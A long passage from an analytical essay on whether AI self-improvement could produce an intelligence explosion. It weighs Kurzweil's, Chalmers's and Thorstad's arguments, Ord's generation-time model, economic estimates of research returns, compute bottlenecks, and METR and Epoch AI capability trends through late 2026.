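Faster machines can also speed up research without being any more intelligent. In the speed explosion that Chalmers takes from Solomonoff, the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the process reaches its limit after four years. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), distinguishes this from an explosion of intelligence. A program that runs a thousand times faster does a year's thinking in under nine hours but reaches the same conclusions.

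Unlike Good's argument, the speed explosion argument relies on a historical trend. The two years come from the historical doubling time of computer hardware, and the argument assumes that every future doubling will take the same amount of work. The record does not show this, because it measures only calendar time, and the industry kept to its schedule while spending more and more on research. If each doubling takes 50 per cent more work than the last, the limit comes after eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work, the faster machines only offset the extra work, so every doubling takes two years and there is no limit date.

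The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) works out a second difficulty in detail in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He points out that machines improve in discrete rounds, since someone has to design, build or train each new system before it can work on the next. He calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that a quantity can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation times shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. If there is any minimum generation time, no amount of improvement per round is enough.

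Suppose a machine's capability starts at 2 and rises at a yearly rate equal to its square. If it improves continuously, its capability becomes infinite after half a year. If it instead improves once a year, adding the square of its capability each time, the values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the capability is finite at every date.

Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, partly because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord finds that it is the default outcome when improvement comes in rounds, which gives Kurzweil another reason for his view. A speed explosion could still be dangerous if each round took some minimum time. If rounds in Chalmers's example could never take less than a month, speed would still grow about 4,000-fold a year once rounds became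 that short.

Ord's theorem also shows that an infinite result can be misleading. If generation times halve, even the slow series in the third row of the table becomes infinite after four years, because infinitely many generations fit into that time. But the fiftieth generation would have to finish its work in a tenth of a microsecond, and it would be only 56 per cent more intelligent than the creators of the first generation.

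### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate far beyond that level. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow: new ideas become harder to find, one slow component can hold up a whole process, physical limits eventually apply, and intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware it runs on.

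The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks in what sense that could be true. He also cites a study by Thompson and colleagues that examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, researchers used exponentially more computing power and got roughly linear gains in performance.

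This objection is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than for Chalmers, because Kurzweil defines his threshold in terms of computing power. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of intelligence. The growth from 1972 to 2022 then amounts to seven and a half of these steps, and Kurzweil's billionfold threshold amounts to nine. Nine steps could still add a great deal of intelligence, but the result no longer looks obviously like a rupture in history.

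However, whether gains in chess count as linear also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 to odds of 100 to 1, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad could fairly reply that nobody has shown which scale is relevant to designing AI.

Recent defenders avoid the problem by counting researchers instead of measuring minds. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) summarises an argument by Chan and colleagues in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. In the simplest such models, AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If researchers make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. Ord calls this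 a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on raising their intelligence.

Diminishing returns remain a problem in this version. Twice as many researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much, and each further improvement may be harder. Thorstad argues that machines cannot avoid the second effect, because it comes from the problem and not from the researcher. He is right, but the workforce also grows, so the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the difficulty of further improvement. Economists express this with a returns parameter r, which must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead uses separate returns to efficiency and capability, both of which must exceed 1.

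### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to critics of the singularity in *Rebooting the singularity*, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites as a 2025 manuscript on the PhilPapers archive. They distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis, which relies on ambitious growth assumptions like those Thorstad attacks, from a weak one with more modest assumptions. They argue that the weak hypothesis is much easier to defend and would be nearly as worrying for anyone concerned about AI safety. They also defend the strong hypothesis, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would take off.

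Thorstad responded to this kind of defence in the podcast, recorded in October 2025, without naming anyone. He describes the weak hypothesis as the claim that AI will grow more capable, but that growth need not accelerate and machines need not become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He does not object to people making this claim, but says it needs its own discussion. He thinks they are using the word "weak" to back out of what they said before. Until very recently, he says, everyone agreed that a singularity involved accelerating growth and a discontinuity in history.

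He is right that evidence for the weak claim does not support the strong one, but his history is too simple. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on his first paper, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. This definition does not require growth to accelerate. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, steady exponential growth that doubles intelligence every four and a half years would produce it in thirty years, and computing power per dollar grows faster than that. The definition still requires machines far more intelligent than people, so someone who gives up both that requirement and acceleration is defending a different thesis.

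*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses the labels differently. It calls a singularity "weak" if machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and "strong" if machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. A person can therefore accept the strong hypothesis that Thorstad attacks, in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, and still reject a strong singularity in this earlier sense.

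### What Kurzweil would have to add

Kurzweil's price curve concerns only the cost of calculations. To get from there to an intelligence explosion, he would have to add these premises:

1. **A self-amplifying capacity.** He would have to name something other than calculations per second, such as skill at AI research, and say how to compare it across people and machines.
2. **A conversion from computing to that capacity.** He would need to know how much research skill a given amount of computing produces, and how this depends on software and data.
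3. **An extendible method.** People must be able to create systems with more of the capacity than they have themselves. Copying the brain would not be enough, though training might be.
4. **Returns that hold up.** Each generation's gain must lead to a similar gain in the next, for as many generations as superintelligence requires. At 10 per cent a time, a hundredfold increase takes 49.
5. **Short generations.** To fit 49 generations into thirty years, designing, building and training each one would have to take about seven months on average.
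6. **A link to abilities that matter.** Better AI research must also bring better science, engineering or whatever else is supposed to transform human life.
7. **No defeaters.** People must not stop the process, whether by choice or through a disaster, and the machines must be willing to create their successors. Chalmers thinks that a lack of motivation, or a decision to prevent the process, is the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

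## Returns to research effort and the conditions for explosive growth

Kurzweil would have to add premises to his argument, and the one about returns is the hardest to settle by reasoning. Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about it, and neither has measurements. Economists have measurements for a similar question, because they have long studied how much more a field improves when the amount of human research in it doubles.

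### The threshold at r = 1

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when researchers find a way to get the same performance from half the computing power. Let R be research effort, for example the number of people working on the problem. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that several writers now apply to AI. With a constant left out, it is

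dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^m.

The exponent m describes how much extra researchers add at any one time. If m were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress, but m is usually lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b describes how much harder the work gets as the easy improvements run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−b) × R^m. If b is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, software improves at half its earlier percentage rate once it is four times as efficient.

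If R grows steadily, A settles into steady growth as well. Its growth rate can stay constant only if A^b grows as fast as R^m, so

growth rate of A = (m/b) × growth rate of R.

The ratio m/b is the returns parameter r, the number of times efficiency doubles with each doubling of research effort. A chart like Kurzweil's shows only the left-hand side of this equation. Steady exponential progress is compatible with an r of 0.3 or 3, depending on how fast research effort grew.

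Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers those chips can run then grows in proportion to A, so R does too, and

dA/dt = A^(1 + m − b).

Growth accelerates if this exponent is above 1, which requires m > b and therefore r > 1. Kurzweil's simplest model is the case m = b = 1, where the exponent is exactly 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(b − m) times as long as the one before. If b is 0.5 and m is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling is about 7 per cent shorter than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. If m is 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling is about 7 per cent longer. The table gives the total time needed, in multiples of the first doubling time.

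| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 40 | about a trillionfold | 14.0 | 40 | 209 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 14.9 | never | never |

If the first doubling takes six months, a trillionfold gain takes seven years when r is 1.2 and more than a century when r is 0.8.

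### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that research gets harder. It estimates that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This shows that b is above zero for chips, but it doesn't put r below 1, so returns can still be high enough for explosive growth. An 18-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings in the number of transistors.

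The returns look much lower for the US economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of 0.27. Their own preferred method gives about 0.32.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a fuller statistical model to the same data and got about 0.25. They also found that the data provide little evidence that research affects productivity. The two series rise together so closely that, for estimating m and b separately, 67 years of figures contain only about as much information as three independent years. Erdil et al. could not rule out an m of zero, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference. Anyone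 who uses the low estimate for the US economy therefore needs other grounds for assuming that research affects productivity.

### Estimates for software

Software is more directly relevant to an intelligence explosion, and Erdil and colleagues examined five areas of it. Their best data were for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains since 2013 into equivalent gains in speed and measured research effort by the number of test games its developers ran each day.

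Dividing the annual growth rate of efficiency, 55 per cent, by that of effort, 23 per cent, gives an r of 2.4, which suggests an explosion. The full statistical model gives 0.83 from the same data, which suggests a slowdown. Erdil and colleagues trust the lower figure more, because division works only when both quantities have been growing steadily, and Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Their measure of effort also counts experiments run on computers, which additional AI researchers would not supply.

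For the other four areas, they counted the authors of research papers and had only an average rate of improvement to set against them.

| Area | Period | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1948–2014 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, assuming that research helps |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25 to 3.10 |
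| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has an unusually weak basis. Erdil and colleagues had no measured doubling time for the efficiency of these programs, so they combined one study's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. They describe all four estimates based on counting authors as tentative.

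In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the evidence favours returns high enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) quotes a later estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, which adjusts for kinds of progress that efficiency figures miss. It puts r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both fast explosions and growth that soon fades. The paper behind that estimate, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledges that both it and Eth and Davidson's paper draw heavily on figures that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Because these papers interpret much the same data, their agreement adds little evidence.

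### Experiments need chips

The threshold of 1 assumes that research requires only AI researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments.

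If the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips for experiments doesn't, the effect on research progress depends on how well labour can replace computing. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose a lab's research depends equally on labour and experiments at first, and its AI workforce then grows a thousandfold while its supply of chips for experiments stays the same.

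| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort | Most that labour alone could add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266-fold | no limit |
| 1 | 32-fold | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the lab's research effort, and no value of r could keep an explosion going. At an elasticity of 1, effort grows without limit but more slowly than the workforce. To sustain an explosion, r must then exceed 2 instead of 1 if labour accounts for half of research effort. If labour accounts for a third, r must exceed 3, which is above most estimates for software.

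The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from how AI companies responded to changes in their relative price. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive. One reason is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get larger as models do. A fixed stock of chips allows many useful tests if labs can trust results from small models, but few if an idea has to be tested at nearly full scale before anyone can rely on it.

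Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so progress in software could ease the bottleneck by itself. If researchers kept their models the same size, each doubling of efficiency would double both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers, and the threshold would return to 1. The reply is weaker if progress depends on ever larger models, because these would use up the compute saved.

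Some evidence suggests that part of what looks like progress in software depends on growth in computing power. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that new algorithms improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the most extreme version of this dependence, better algorithms help only until they match the computing power available for training, and then progress stops until someone adds chips.

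Computing is only one possible bottleneck. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that step, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to cause growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and further growth then depends on progress elsewhere. The title of Phil Trammell's report for Epoch AI (July 2026), cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), makes the related point that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research. Such limits lower m in the equation.

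### Improvement in rounds

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but in Ord's analysis machines improve in rounds. He separates the length of a round from the gain it brings, and different combinations of the two lead to different kinds of growth.

| Gain in each round | All rounds equally long | Each round 10 per cent shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount | straight line | infinite at a finite date |
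| The same percentage | exponential | infinite at a finite date |
| A rising percentage | faster than exponential, never infinite | infinite at a finite date |

Rounds of improvement differ greatly in length. In Ord's examples, an AI system might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements to make. He therefore expects the rounds that matter to have a minimum length.

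Suppose each round of improvement adds 10 per cent to a machine's capability. The first round takes six months, and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month. They stop getting shorter after 18 rounds, or a little over four years. Capability grows by 21 per cent a year at first and triples every year once the rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is faster than exponential only during those first four years, when capability rises less than sixfold. Ord thinks a real explosion could well have this shape, with steady growth at human speed, then acceleration, then steady growth at machine speed and finally a ceiling.

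Training time sets a similar limit when r is 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, the eleventh takes three, about as long as Davidson and colleagues say companies need to train a leading model. For doublings to keep getting faster after that, each new model would have to bring more than one doubling, or training would have to take less time.

Ord also treats a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 as limited evidence against one. Whether growth runs to infinity depends on the returns at every level still to come, and a measurement covers only the levels already reached. An r of 1.2 today could fall to 0.8 after a few more doublings, or an r of 0.8 could rise to 1.2.

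Progress could still be fast with an r below 1. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress at the old speed would take a year. The value of r bears only on whether research keeps accelerating, not on whether AI speeds it up in the first place.

### Software, chip design and chip production

The discussion so far has assumed that chips stay fixed. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, so that the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

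Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, and then chip production. Software research takes place entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes between specialists outside those companies, and chip production needs robots with a wide range of physical skills.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would keep accelerating | Room for growth before physical limits |
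|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train new models | about 50% | about 10^12 |
| Chip technology | many months, to adapt factories and print chips | about 65% | about 10^6 |
| Chip production | years, to build factories | about 80% | about 10^5 on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent if both software and chip technology feed back, and at about 90 per cent with all three loops. Their percentages are rough judgements and leave out regulation and conflict. The chances are higher where the delays are longer because the evidence for increasing returns is better outside software. For chips, they use the same historical figure of about five doublings for each doubling of research, though they expect it to be lower if AI supplies the thinking but not the equipment. For production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement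 in the robots would take the returns above 1.

A weak software feedback loop would delay explosive growth but not rule it out. In one scenario, AI quickly improves its software about a thousandfold, then progress slows, and growth speeds up again only when better chips and new factories arrive.

The last column depends on physical limits. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations. If the first AI to match the best human experts needs 10^29, software could become 100,000 times as efficient just by matching the brain. Davidson and colleagues guess, with very wide uncertainty, that a further factor of 10^7 may be possible beyond that. Together these make about 40 doublings, the third row of the earlier table, which would be enough for an r slightly above 1 to make a noticeable difference.

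Landauer's principle limits chips by setting a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Current chip designs could improve about a hundredfold, and a technology close to Landauer's limit about a millionfold. Computers that avoid erasing information might go further. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold with energy available on Earth, and by another factor of a billion if people captured all the sun's energy.

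These limits are a problem for reaching Kurzweil's threshold, which would require a dollar to buy about 2 × 10^11 times as much computing power as it did with the best AI chip at the end of 2025. If better chip technology can improve this by a factor of only 10^6, the remaining factor of 200,000 has to come from making chips far more cheaply or from computers that aren't bound by Landauer's limit. Kurzweil's price curve continues through this range with no change in trend.

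### How strong the loop is now

Economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to work out whether AI progress already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies r by the extra research effort that a more capable model brings and by the extra capability that more efficient software brings. The product must exceed 1 for progress to sustain itself.

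They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and the main inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate from the past relation between computing and scores that gaining one point on the index takes about 15 per cent more software efficiency, which requires about 15 per cent more research effort when r is 1. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

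The estimate of the actual figure uses Anthropic as its example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

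Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably much too high because it is self-reported. In METR's survey of technical workers, also self-reported, the gain was between 1.4-fold and twofold, or 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also needs more than engineers' time. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, even a fourfold gain in labour productivity adds only about 3 per cent per point.

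The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. Estimates of how fast software improves range from 2.5-fold a year for the basic training of large models to tenfold when later stages of development are included. If research inputs triple each year, the slower rate gives an r of 0.8 and a threshold of about 18 per cent. The faster rate gives an r of 2.1 and a threshold of about 7 per cent, which Anthropic's self-reported gain would already exceed. The conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain itself is therefore reasonable but not secure, though it is stronger if the staff survey overstates the gain as much as Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

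Other figures from the companies suggest the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project, the models it released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

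These are all the companies' own figures, and none measures how fast AI improves. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. The OpenAI figure describes an input. If research effort has grown that quickly and software efficiency has not sped up to match, that is evidence for a lower r, though the share may have started from almost nothing.

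Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predictions, gave an 8 per cent chance.

AI companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing much about their methods. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of the companies' research spending goes on running AI systems. They suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said that more researchers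 would hardly help without more computing power, that would suggest the software loop is weak even if r is well above 1.

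## What trends in AI capability show

Kurzweil charted the cost of computing. Newer forecasts start from trends in what AI systems can do, so they don't require an estimate of how much computation corresponds to intelligence. But they still extrapolate from a trend, and forecasters who use the same data disagree about its shape.

### Measuring AI in human working time

The best known of these curves is METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. The easiest, such as picking out a certain type of file by its name, take seconds. A harder one, rewriting a financial program to run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, and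 each task's length is the average time of those who succeeded.

Kwa and colleagues then ran leading AI models on the tasks about eight times each. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so for each model they fitted a curve equivalent to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. It refers to how long a person would need, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

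OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80 per cent success were typically about a fifth as long, which makes β about 0.86. On that curve, a model like o3 would succeed on 80 per cent of 22-minute tasks and 20 per cent of nine-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about half a minute, though Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure reliability that high with confidence.

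The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, with a 95 per cent range of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this growth rate than in any single horizon, because an easier set of tasks would have raised every model's score. The length of a horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure the tasks. On a few tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

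### One record, three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. The horizon's doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table extends each trend for three years from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month in the table is 167 hours.

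| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Horizon in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 (original paper) | 207 days | 39-fold | 5 weeks of work |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 330-fold | 10½ months of work |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 5,100-fold | nearly 14 years of work |

The choice of starting year changes the result 130-fold. AI systems would be able to do about half of month-long software tasks by late 2028 on the slowest trend and by early 2027 on the fastest. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for this, which includes Kurzweil's date of 2029.

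The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives 1,060-fold growth in three years instead of 5,100-fold. METR considers the new set better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

METR is also running out of tasks long enough for models to fail, which it needs to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent range of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) had already described the new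 task set as nearly saturated.

Newer figures haven't solved this problem. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, which is past METR's limit. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later estimated 30 to 40 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Todd converted scores on a different index into task lengths, so his estimate assumes that scores and task lengths are still related as they were before.

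### The change of slope in 2024

Shorter doubling times for more recent periods suggest that progress sped up, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows this more clearly. Most tests of AI become too easy within one to three years. The index combines many of them by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were never given the same test. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

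Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90 per cent. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At that rate, the doubling time fell from about 228 days to 122, close to METR's figures for the longer and shorter periods.

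The online essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and points out that its units, like those of any scale of intelligence, are open to doubt. A bend in the curve could therefore come partly from the scale. Growth in METR's time horizon, which has a natural unit, also sped up in 2024, but by 40 per cent and in October.

The earlier trend line gave no sign of the change. Anyone who extended it for two years from April 2024 would have predicted a gain of 16 points instead of 30. The line's slope was also uncertain, because Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are unreliable.

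Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Companies train these models heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year, while models without this training have gained 6 points a year. This comparison is useful, though companies may also have put less effort into the models that improved more slowly. The dates fit the explanation less well, since the index sped up five months before the first reasoning model came out.

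Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the explanation by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the later part. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test does not settle the growth rate. The two-line fit also requires identifying which models are reasoning models, and a forecaster in 2023 could not have known that this category would exist.

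The fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Models got five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not targeted. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. This supports the explanation but also means progress may not have sped up everywhere.

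A self-improvement loop should make the slope keep rising, but after the change the index settled on a new straight line. People were also still doing nearly all the research in 2024. One new training method is enough to explain the new line, because it raised the rate of progress without making each further improvement come sooner than the last.

### A second change, inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported another acceleration, and this time it believes AI was the main cause. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. METR estimates that the rate of improvement increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

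The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models gives an estimate of 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or the rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, which would make 1.4 too low.

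METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training computation, because companies also spend money on staff and experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the 80 per cent guess.

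Even if METR is right about the cause, AI may have raised the pace once without starting a process that keeps raising it. A year of data after the change is not enough to tell which happened. Suppose progress does follow a hyperbola, so that its rate is inversely proportional to the time left before progress becomes infinite. The date it becomes infinite then depends heavily on how much the rate rose between the middle of METR's earlier period and the middle of its later one. If the rate rose by a factor of 1.9, the date is around September 2027. If it rose by a factor of 1.4, the date is mid-2029, and if by 1.1, 2039.

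### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Its forecast gave substantial weight to a faster-than-exponential curve for METR's horizon, on which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes four months, and in the last column each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time.

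| Time from start | Constant doubling time | Doubling time shrinks by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |
| 40 months | 1,024-fold | infinite |

Critics objected that this shape was more an assumption than an inference from data. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the length of tasks AI can handle becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. The choice of 10 per cent therefore largely determines the date. The data could hardly have supplied that number, since the curves for constant and shrinking doubling times differ by only 30 per cent after a year, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranges from 170 to 729 minutes.

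The argument for this shape is conceptual. If an AI system could do everything people can, no task would be too long for it and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the curve must at some point become steeper than an exponential. This is a fair point about the measure, but an infinite horizon is not an intelligence explosion. A pocket calculator can do sums that would take a person weeks, so its horizon for arithmetic is practically unlimited, but it can't design a better calculator. The argument also doesn't show when the curve steepens or by how much.

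Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have since conceded part of the objection. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that people strongly disagree about how much faster than exponential the trend should be, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. It adds that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

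The METR report then surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

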